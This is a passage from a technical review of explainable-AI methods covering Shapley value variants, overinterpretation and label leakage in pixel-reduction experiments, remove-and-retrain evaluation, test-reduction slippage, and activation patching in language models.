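Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. They object that the marginal version combines features from different cases into unrealistic inputs, on which a model has not been trained and may behave erratically. They tested this with artificial data for which the right explanation was known. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect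 the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest Shapley values.

The marginal version failed this test for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and for two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional version failed far less often. Frye and colleagues traced the errors to the mixed inputs. A case is an outlier when its features disagree, and combining readings from different cases produced features that disagreed, so the calculation was creating new outliers. The marginal values for *g* go wrong in the same way, because taking *x*₁ from one case and *x*₂ from another can make the sensors disagree.

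This is good evidence that mixed inputs can distort an explanation of ordinary behaviour. It doesn't answer Janzing and colleagues' objection, because the feature that deserved no credit in this experiment was never just a stand-in for one that the model read.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues suggests that conditional values describe the data as much as the model. They trained a model to predict from ten answers in a drug survey whether someone had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and calculated Shapley values from those models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional values for the original model. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength, since the values show which features predict the label. But if 1,024 other models lead to the same values, they can't reveal much about how the original model in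 particular uses its inputs.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They argue for the marginal version when, for example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. They trained a linear model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and set the highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

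However, the test favoured the marginal version. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. This is how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to the average. A real applicant may also be unable to change one feature without changing others, as with the separated man in the census data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional version with a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a linear model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. The biologist has no particular interest in which gene from a group the model selects. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes the model had not selected.

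They also trained a model to predict deaths from four features, excluding body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features such as waist measurement. This would be a mistake if the explanation were meant to describe which inputs the model uses. But if the excluded feature were ethnicity, an auditor might want to know that the model's outputs varied with ethnicity through other features.

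Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both versions, because the conditional version needs an additional model of how the features are related and the marginal version needs unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the model's own use of features from the dependencies between them. For *f*, a separation like this would show that all of *x*₂'s credit came from its link to *x*₁.

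### Models that differ only where no data occur

Two models can behave identically on every input that occurs and differently on others, and this can mislead explanations that rely on altered inputs.

It can also mislead the metrics that researchers use to judge explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on ten models of this kind, using lending and criminal justice data. The researchers knew which feature determined each model's outputs on real data, so a good metric should have scored the explanation naming that feature above the misleading ones. Two metrics that alter features and measure the change in output failed in half of their 20 comparisons. The researchers' own metric, AXE, uses only real data points and made no errors in its ten comparisons.

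AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases that are most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. The model's behaviour outside the data therefore doesn't affect AXE, but AXE has the weakness of every method that uses only occurring inputs. It would give a perfect score to an explanation of *f* that named *x*₂, because cases that match on *x*₂ also match on *x*₁. The result is strong evidence against relying on altered inputs when someone may have an interest in disguising a model, but weaker evidence that AXE identifies the features a model uses.

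### What would settle the question for a given use

The choice depends partly on which inputs the model could receive. Sensors break, so an engineer should expect *x*₁ and *x*₂ to disagree one day even if they never have. The full explanation of why the alarm is silent, that there is no warning signal and the sensors agree, is then the useful one. But if *x*₁ and *x*₂ were two copies of one database field, they could never differ, and *x*₃ alone would be a better explanation. The data are the same in both cases, so choosing between the explanations requires knowing how the inputs arise.

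Some constraints are safe to rely on. In Gorji and Rubin's medical data, a field with four options became four yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which had to be "yes". Software can enforce this, so the model's response to two "yes" values doesn't matter. A constraint that has only been observed in past data is much less safe to rely on, particularly if the model will be used on a different population or an attacker can choose its inputs.

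The choice also depends on what the reader wants to know. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model uses an applicant's district needs pairs of inputs that differ only in district, even if few such pairs exist. Checking whether the model's decisions differ between districts instead requires the inputs that occur in practice, and a lender could pass one audit and fail the other. Sarpong and Commey's proposal that researchers report how they treated absent features would at least show readers which question a study answered.

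Real data can sometimes answer both questions. If a few people with low incomes do live in the wealthy district, the model's decisions about them help show whether it uses income or the district. It makes sense to look for such cases first. When two features never vary separately in the data, as with *x*₁ and *x*₂, someone has to test an unfamiliar input, examine the model's internals or leave the question open.

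For text and code, it is much harder to say which inputs occur. Most sentences people write are new, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. If a rare word appears in only one review, that word is sufficient over the occurring inputs for whatever label the review received, simply because no other review contains it. A realistic test therefore requires judging which unseen completions are plausible, and errors in that judgement will affect the explanation.

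Code2Vec's reduced method shows that a call named `onCreate` and a few other fragments are enough for the network to predict that name when nothing replaces the deleted code. Testing the broader claim that the network generally copies the name from such a call would require putting the call into many ordinary methods with other names and measuring how often the prediction became `onCreate`. Similarly, asking the SQuAD model other questions containing "did" about the same passage would show whether the word is enough even alongside other words or only when the rest of the question is missing.

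## Whether the surviving features carry real information about the label

A reduced input that means nothing to people may still preserve a pattern in the data. For example, bamboo helps predict that a photograph shows a panda, so a model could reasonably answer "panda" from the bamboo alone. But the model may have learned nothing about such inputs, in which case its answer is an accident of how it extrapolates. To find out, one can train a new model on reduced inputs and test it on others it hasn't seen. The new model can do well only if the reduced inputs contain some information about the correct label.

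Carter and colleagues studied overinterpretation, their name for confident classification of image parts that have no visible meaning. They trained new image classifiers on only the surviving pixels, which an earlier network had chosen, and these classifiers predicted the labels very well. The main doubt is whether the information about the label came from the pixels themselves or from the way the earlier network chose them.

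### Training new networks on a few pixels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, ships and birds. Carter and colleagues trained a network on the full photographs and then ran backward selection on each. They kept the 5% of pixels that the search masked last, about 51 out of 1,024, in their original colours and set the rest to the average colour of the dataset. The search preserved confidence in the class the network had predicted rather than the true class, so that the selected pixels couldn't reveal the right answer when the network was wrong.

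They processed the training and test photographs in this way, trained new networks on the remnants with the true labels, and tested them on the remnants of the test photographs. For comparison, they repeated the training with 5% of pixels chosen at random. The results for ResNet20, the smallest of their three networks, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 92.52% |
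| full images | selected 5% | 92.48% |
| full images | random 5% | 9.98% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.49% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.25% |

The original network's 92.48% on selected pixels is expected, because the search chose those pixels to keep its predictions confident. Its average confidence rose by 0.035. The 92.49% for new networks that had never seen a full photograph is more important. If the selected pixels had been meaningless and the original network merely overconfident, as Feng and colleagues suspected of text models, the new networks would have had nothing to learn from. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain "valid statistical signals" that also hold for new images.

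People could make little use of the remnants. Four participants classified 100 of them, all from photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people on full photographs. With half the pixels visible, they reached 68.2%. The remnants therefore look meaningless to people, but people might still be able to learn to read them, because the participants saw no labelled examples, while the new networks trained on tens of thousands.

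### ImageNet and random pixels

Carter and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, keeping 10% of the pixels. Masking one pixel at a time would have taken about four billion runs of the network per photograph, so they used gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time. The table gives the results for the network Inception v3. In the last column, an answer is correct if the true class is among the five classes the network rates most likely.

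| Trained on | Tested on | Top choice correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| full images | selected 10% | 73.9% | 83.4% |
| full images | random 10% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| selected 10% | selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| random 10% | random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

The selected pixels again supported accurate classification, but a network trained on random pixels did nearly as well, and slightly better on the top-five measure. Because the positions of random pixels can't depend on what a photograph shows, that network's 64.5% accuracy is strong evidence that a scattered tenth of the pixels carries a great deal of real information about the label. It also means that the original network scored 0.8% on such pixels because the input was unfamiliar, not because information was missing.

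Some ImageNet examples suggest what the patterns are. In a photograph labelled "pizza", most of the surviving pixels were on the plate and the table. For a panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. These backgrounds plausibly predict the labels in this dataset, though they would be poor evidence elsewhere.

### Other networks and wrong predictions

The selected pixels worked badly on other networks that had not trained on them. A ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels from CIFAR-10 images with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18 trained from a different random seed scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and a VGG16, which has a different design, scored 27.5%. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' reduced sentences usually kept their label on a second network, although there were only three possible labels.

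Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns to use different ones. Unfamiliarity must also matter, since ordinary networks, which weren't trained on random pixels, do no better than chance on them even when they contain usable information. As Hase and colleagues warned, a remnant's effect on a network depends heavily on the seed.

At every confidence threshold that Carter and colleagues tried, the subsets of pixels sufficient for a prediction were smaller on average for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified photographs, which should have made the subsets larger, so confidence doesn't explain the difference. Errors may depend on less evidence. But Rabin and colleagues found no such difference in code models, so a small reduced input is not a general sign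 that a prediction is wrong.

The number of separate sufficient subsets may be more informative. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) divided 50,000 ImageNet photographs into regions and searched, without using the true labels, for non-overlapping sets of regions that each preserved a network's prediction. The network was right 53.8% of the time when they found one set, 80.8% when they found two, and 93.7% when they found ten or more. The pizza photographs with only one set tended to lack tomato sauce or toppings, and some did not show pizza at all. These results suggest the subsets often correspond to real evidence, but they don't establish how much any one subset contains.

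### How the choice of features can reveal the class

The network that selected the pixels had access to the whole photograph, so the pixels' positions could reveal the class, as the positions of the selected words could in Jacovi and Goldberg's text classifiers. A new network could then classify well from the positions alone, without using any colour.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that trains a selector and a classifier together. On images of handwritten digits, the selector passed a single pixel to the classifier, which then identified the digit with 96% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had already identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

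Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to calculate. An input has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. A selector hides features by this rule:

| Features | What the selector keeps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | the first feature, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | the second feature, 1 | 1 |
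| 1, 0 | the second feature, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector hides 62.5% of the features, but anyone who knows the rule can still tell the label every time. But someone who sees only that the first feature is 1 and doesn't know why the selector kept it can't tell whether the label is 1 or 2.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate these sources of information mathematically. Write *C* for the class, *M* for the mask, which records the positions of the kept features, and *x′* for the remnant with its gaps filled. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) measures in bits how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Then

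*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x′*)

The left-hand side is all the information about the class that a new network could find in the remnant. The first term on the right is what the remnant adds for someone who already knows the mask, and the second is the information in the mask by itself. The third term subtracts what the mask would add for someone who already has the remnant. If every gap has the same recognisable colour, the whole mask can be recovered from the remnant, so the third term is zero and the left-hand side includes all of the mask's information about the class.

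In the example with two features, the label is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so there are 1.5 bits of uncertainty about it. The mask removes all of it, because the label is always 2 when the selector keeps the first feature, 1 when it keeps the second, and 0 when it keeps neither. The values of the kept features add no information, so the equation is 1.5 = 0 + 1.5 − 0. A selector that always kept the first feature would provide only 0.5 bits, all from the feature's value.

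### How much masks reveal in practice

Rong and colleagues measured this kind of leakage on CIFAR-10. They ranked the pixels of each photograph with gradient-based explanation methods, turned the rankings into black-and-white masks, and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing method, compared with about 85% for a network given full photographs. A separate small network could identify the filled pixels almost perfectly when they were all set to the dataset's average colour, the same fill that Carter and colleagues used.

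This is the closest available test of the objection to Carter and colleagues' experiment, though it used different masks. The masks may be informative partly because they trace the shapes of objects. If an explanation method highlights the edge of a horse, the mask shows the horse's outline, which is real information about the photograph but comes from all the pixels the method examined, not only from those it kept.

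Making the gaps harder to recognise lowered accuracy only moderately. Rong and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that one of the revealing methods ranked highest and trained new networks on the resulting images. The networks' accuracy was 76.9% when the gaps had a fixed colour, 72.8% when each gap was a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours, and 68.7% when a generative model filled them. The kept colours therefore seem to contain much of the same information as the mask. But a network could still partly detect the filled pixels, and blending spreads the kept colours into the gaps, so this experiment doesn't show how much information would remain if the mask were completely hidden.

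*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) fills gaps with values drawn at random from the data. A network would have to learn how the features normally go together before it could recognise such a value as a replacement. The paper reports no leakage in its experiments, including some with highly correlated features. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels are so similar that a random colour would often stand out.

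Deleting words leaves no gaps, so when the SQuAD model answered from "did", its input did not show which positions in the question were missing. A model trained on such fragments could still learn something from which word was kept.

### Searching for evidence on one side

Leakage can also occur without a code hidden in the positions, when a search keeps the evidence for one class and deletes the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means patient. Deleting "denies" leaves only genuine words from the note, but could make a return to hospital look 80% likely when the full note supports only 55%.

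They prove three results. If a method uses the true label to choose features, those features can predict the label better than the complete input does. If the method uses only the input, this can't happen on average, because the selection contains no information that the input lacks. But for particular inputs, a method that chooses features to support the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is.

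Carter and colleagues' search used the predicted class, so the second and third results apply. This avoided leaking the true labels of the test photographs, but the search still favoured one class. The ImageNet results are consistent with the one-sided evidence that this would produce. When the original Inception v3 saw the selected pixels instead of full photographs, its top-1 accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but its top-5 accuracy fell by 10. The search had probably deleted evidence for the runners-up, which include the correct class in many of the network's errors.

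To rule out leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues require that the probability of selecting a set of features depend only on the values of those features. Backward selection doesn't meet this condition because changing a pixel that it later discards can change which pixels it keeps. Delta debugging doesn't meet it either, since it tests the other parts of the input before discarding them. Nearly every reduced input in this debate could therefore leak some information, so the important question is how much.

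### Whether the controls rule out leakage

Random pixels are the most obvious control in Carter and colleagues' experiment. Choosing pixels at random cannot leak the label, so the 50.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must come from real information in the pixels. Accuracy on the selected pixels is 92.49%, and the improvement could come from more informative pixels, from leakage or from both.

As a second control, Carter and colleagues trained a different kind of network on the remnants. This worked for all six pairings, and they concluded that the remnants did not contain features specific to one model. The full results suggest another interpretation. Each row below shows the network that chose the pixels, and each column shows the network trained on them.

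| Pixels chosen by | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| nobody (full images) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which network had chosen the pixels. ResNet20 scored 94.9% on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen, compared with 92.5% on full photographs. A remnant can't contain more information about the label than the photograph it came from. But ResNet18, which has about 40 times as many parameters, had already done the difficult part of the classification, and its choice of pixels reflected the result. ResNet18's accuracy fell by almost three points when it used pixels chosen by the weaker ResNet20.

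The simplest explanation is that the new networks learned to recover the class the first network had predicted, including its mistakes. Comparing the errors photograph by photograph would test this, but Carter and colleagues report only overall accuracy. It is also unclear from the table whether the predicted class was encoded in the pixels' positions or their colours, since a new architecture could have learned to use either.

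The other controls don't rule out leakage either. Remnants also worked on a newly collected set of test photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur, but the first network chose the pixels in those tests too. Remnants stayed small and meaningless after the networks' overconfidence was corrected, but this has no bearing on leakage. None of these controls involved training a network on the masks alone.

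The positions also depended on details of the search. With ResNet20, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs. Carter and colleagues traced this to how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke ties at random, the surviving pixels moved towards the centre.

### What retraining can show about the original model

Carter and colleagues' method resembles a common test of explanations called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. ROAR deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method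 is supposed to be.

After Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered photographs scored 63.53%. Because even random removal lowers the original network's accuracy so much, almost any ranking of pixels appears to find important ones unless the network is retrained. Several popular gradient methods did worse than a random ranking when tested with retraining.

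Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, the original network may still have relied on those pixels, because other features can carry the same information. In the alarm example, the model is *f* = *x*₁, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. If ROAR removes *x*₁, a new model can learn to use *x*₂ and lose no accuracy, so *x*₁ seems unimportant although *f* uses nothing else. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they remove increasing shares of the input to look for that point.

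Training a new model on what remains, as Carter and colleagues did, has the opposite problem. If only *x*₂ is kept, the new model will predict the output of *f* perfectly from a feature that *f* ignores. So even identical accuracy doesn't show that the two models rely on the same features. Carter and colleagues report that their networks trained on selected pixels did poorly on full photographs, with ResNet20 scoring 21%, and say these networks may have used different features from the original. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to test its own explanation method, describes the results as evidence about the key features of the dataset more than about a particular model.

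Leakage affects ROAR too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels to predict the label. If a good explanation method removes the outline of a horse, the hole is still horse-shaped, so accuracy may hardly fall. Rong and colleagues found that one method ranked best of four when they kept its top pixels and worst when they removed them. Across eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, but it rose to 0.61 when they filled the gaps with a blend of neighbouring colours. Leakage was therefore probably responsible for much of the disagreement.

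A good ROAR score can also have little to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produced. Blurring a map without using the model can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring groups the removed pixels into solid patches, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

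Retraining can show that a set of remnants contains information about the label, but not that the original model used that information. If the original model was used to select the remnants, retraining also can't show whether the surviving features carried the information before the selection.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage suggests what to measure. Write *x_S* for the kept pixels. A selector does not leak the label if

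*p*(*y* | *x_S*) = *p*(*y* | *x_S*, the selector chose *S*)

The left-hand side is the probability of label *y* given the colours at those positions. The right-hand side is also conditional on the selector having picked those positions. Networks trained on selected pixels learn the right-hand side, and Carter and colleagues have already measured their accuracy. A network that learns the left-hand side is still missing.

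Jethani and colleagues proposed such a network, EVAL-X, in 2021. It trains on randomly masked inputs, so it learns what the visible features imply about the label, but not how a selector chooses features. Researchers can then test it on the features a selector chose. Carter and colleagues already had suitable networks, which they had trained on a random 5% of pixels. They report how these networks performed on random pixels and on full photographs, but not on the selected pixels.

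A low score in that test could reflect unfamiliar mask shapes rather than a lack of information about the label, because selected pixels may form clusters that random masks almost never produce. Training could avoid this problem by giving each photograph the mask that backward selection produced for a different photograph, picked at random. The network would then learn the shapes of the masks, but a mask would contain no information about the photograph it covered.

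Two further tests would make the result easier to interpret. One is to train a network on Carter and colleagues' masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with theirs. The other is to run backward selection in favour of a randomly chosen wrong class. If a search can find 51 pixels in a photograph of a ship that lead the borrowed-mask network to classify it as a frog, then finding 51 that lead the network to classify it as a ship is weak evidence that those pixels carry real information about the label.

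If the borrowed-mask network scored close to 92% on the ordinary remnants and rarely accepted the wrong classes, the surviving pixels would themselves carry the information, as Carter and colleagues believe. If it stayed near 50% while the network trained on masks alone approached 92%, the pixels' positions would be revealing the class. If it accepted whichever class the search had favoured, the remnants would mainly reflect the search's ability to find one-sided evidence in almost any photograph.

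## Whether a reduced input triggers the same computation as the original

A reduced input can contain real evidence for the label and still give a misleading explanation. The model may use that evidence when nothing else is present, but reach the same answer through a different computation when it has the full input. The same problem occurs in software testing, where delta debugging sometimes reduces a test that reveals one bug to a test that reveals a different one.

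### Slippage in software testing

Testers call this slippage, a term that Chen, Groce and colleagues introduced in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*. Holmes, Groce and Alipour define it formally in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*. Slippage occurs when a test detects the set of faults *F* but its reduced version detects a different set, *F′*. It is usually harmful when *F′* lacks a fault that was in *F*.

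To measure slippage, Holmes and colleagues planted faults in a 225-line Python program. They made 82 versions with one small fault each, then combined the faults in pairs. They could tell which of the paired faults a test detected by running it on the two single-fault versions. Slightly over 8% of 7,500 tests slipped during reduction. In a further experiment, tests for some pairs of faults slipped up to 83% of the time.

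On SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, only 3 of 113 tests slipped, whereas Chen and colleagues had estimated a rate of 23%. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's more powerful reducer, which deleted characters as well as lines and also simplified the code. If they are right, more aggressive reduction makes slippage more likely. That would be a concern for language models, because reduction often leaves only two or three words of a question.

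MacIver (2019) names slippage and invalid test cases as the two basic problems in writing an oracle. Slippage was also one of the main challenges in building a bug minimiser for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, according to *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022). The usual defence is a stricter oracle, such as one that requires the same error message. This works poorly for miscompilations, where the only symptom is a wrong result. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* warns that reducing a miscompilation without checking for undefined behaviour is "roughly 100% likely" to produce a program that misbehaves because of undefined behaviour instead. A model's label is more like a wrong result than an error message, because it doesn't indicate how the model arrived at it.

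Another defence against slippage is to look for several reduced versions of the same test. Holmes and colleagues removed parts of the first reduced test from the original and ran the reduction again, which recovered the lost fault in 56% of slipped tests on average. Repeating the reduction in random order recovered it in 33%. Applied to a model, either method could return several sufficient subsets of the input, as Carter and colleagues' procedure does, but neither would show which subset the model used on the full input.

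### How a model can change routes

Models can slip because the effects of words on the output do not simply add up. Take a toy sentiment model with two rules. The first outputs "positive" if both "not" and "bad" occur. The second outputs "positive" if "funny" occurs and "bad" does not. For the text "not bad, funny", only the first rule applies. Now delete one word at a time from left to right, keeping each deletion that leaves the output positive:

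| Words tested | First rule | Second rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, funny | off | off | output changes, so "not" goes back |
| not, funny | off | on | still positive, so "bad" stays out |
| not | off | off | output changes, so "funny" goes back |
| funny | off | on | still positive, so "not" stays out |

Deleting "bad" switches the first rule off and the second one on, but the label stays the same throughout. The search ends with "funny", which is 1-minimal. A reader would conclude that the model had responded to "funny", although that word played no part in the original output.

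This couldn't happen if each word added a fixed amount to the model's score, but Feng and colleagues found that the importance rankings of words shift, which shows that real text models do not work this way.

Retraining a model on the reduced inputs wouldn't show whether the original model processes them the same way as the full inputs. A leftover word such as "funny" does suggest a favourable review, so the retrained model could learn from it either way. Researchers have to look inside the original model to find out whether its computation changed.

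### Internal differences between human and machine-generated prompts

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied how two language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, respond internally to different prompts for the same fact, such as which continent a place belongs to. Human prompts for this relation followed patterns such as "X belongs to the continent of Y", where X is the place and the model supplies Y.

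They compared the human prompts with two kinds of machine-generated prompt. AutoPrompt searches the model's vocabulary for five tokens that produce correct answers, and one of its results for OPT-1.3b was "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y". OptiPrompt searches for five vectors (lists of numbers) that take the place of encoded words but need not correspond to any word. Both kinds worked better than the human prompts. The table also gives perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability.

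| | Human | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, OPT-350m | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, OPT-1.3b | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity, OPT-350m | 600 | 40,900 | not measured |
| Perplexity, OPT-1.3b | 400 | 30,300 | not measured |

Kervadec and colleagues examined the units in the models' feed-forward layers, where earlier research had found stored facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activity in any layer.

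In OPT-350m, the words that most strongly activated units typical of human prompts were mainly well-formed English words, while those that most strongly activated units typical of AutoPrompt included many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "json". But this comparison used only 14 units for human prompts and four for AutoPrompt.

The best evidence that human and machine-generated prompts work by separate routes is the correlation between activating similar units and giving the same answer. Among human prompts, this correlation was 0.60 and 0.66 in the two models. Between human and machine-generated prompts, it was between −0.04 and 0.13, so unit overlap was almost unrelated to whether the two prompts gave the same answer.

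The low overlap is weaker evidence. The prompts can't always have produced the same answer, since their accuracies differ by 14 to 29 percentage points. Different wording also lowers overlap by itself, since among prompts of the same kind, overlap rose with input similarity (correlations of 0.65 to 0.89). A reduced input consists entirely of words from the original, so it might activate many more of the same units than an AutoPrompt string does. An active unit is also not necessarily responsible for the output. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not know how the units that respond to punctuation and special characters help produce the correct answers.

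### Unnatural strings that models understand

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, present a result that seems to point the other way. They searched for strings that look like noise to people but from which a model can reconstruct a given sentence. For a sentence *S*, the search looks for the string *x* that maximises

Σ log *P*(*S* | *x*, *t*)

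where *P* is the probability that a model outputs *S* when given *x* and an instruction *t* to reconstruct the sentence. The sum runs over two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and over the instructions used. The search starts with the sentence's own words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and then changes one token at a time. A sentence about a girl collecting starfish turned into a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do".

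Duan and colleagues then gave models these strings as background, followed by a question in ordinary English. One set of questions concerned invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. These are the average accuracies of five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B:

| Background text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
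|---|---|---|
| original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| strings found by the search | 80% | 54% |

The strings recovered 82.0% of the original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the arithmetic, so they carried meaning that was not specific to the two models used in the search. But shuffled words alone recovered over half of the original accuracy on the invented facts, and the searched strings still contained many words from the original sentences. Performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues barred the search from using those words.

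Their internal measurements suggest that the models identify the familiar words and use the question to infer how they fit together. Removing a word from the original sentence usually changed the model's final-layer state more than removing an added word. The model's internal representation of the string also became more like that of the original sentence as the model processed the question.

These findings are compatible with those of Kervadec and colleagues. Duan and colleagues mainly tested whether models could recover information from a string, whereas Kervadec and colleagues tested which units responded. A model could extract the same fact from a scrambled sentence and a normal one while using different units, at least in its early layers. The strings also played different roles in the input, since Duan and colleagues scrambled the facts and kept the question in English, while AutoPrompt's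 tokens replaced the words that specified which fact to supply.

Neither finding concerns inputs made by deleting words. Choosing five tokens freely from OPT's vocabulary of 50,265 gives about 3 × 10²³ possible prompts. Deleting words from a twelve-word question gives at most 4,096 results, all made of the question's own words in their original order. A search of the larger set has far more chances to find an input that triggers an unusual computation, so the differences Kervadec and colleagues found may be larger than those for reduced questions. This argument is weaker for long programs, because they can be shortened in far more ways.

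Duan and colleagues also tested deletion on the arithmetic problems. They kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced the model and deleted the rest. Four models scored between 6% and 25% on these shortened problems, compared with 41% to 75% on the searched strings. But they didn't check whether each deletion changed the answer, and the half-length version of the starfish problem had lost two of the three numbers needed to solve it. The low scores therefore show that careless deletion removes necessary facts, but they don't show how a model processes a reduced input that preserves its output.

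### Noise or a plausible replacement

Researchers who study the internals of models face a choice similar to choosing a replacement function. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal states. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt that no longer leads to "Paris", and repeat this run with one component's state copied from the clean run. The more this restores "Paris", the more important they consider the component.

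*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that encode "Eiffel Tower". The other replaces the name with a similar one, such as "Colosseum", so the model still gets an ordinary prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring groups of middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

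The two methods also gave different results for which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) matter. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They checked 13 of the heads that earlier research had identified as involved. When they measured importance by the change in the probability of the right name, each method detected six of the 13, but at most four heads were detected by both. Noise also made one head appear to harm performance, although the earlier research had found that it helps.

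Noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads attended almost equally to the two names, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of heads that guide the copying fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

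Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are false. For some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that researchers now seldom use noise, partly because with slightly less noise the model can still answer correctly. Replacement also misses some components. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will not reveal components that respond the same way to any political leader, because those components are in the same state in both runs.

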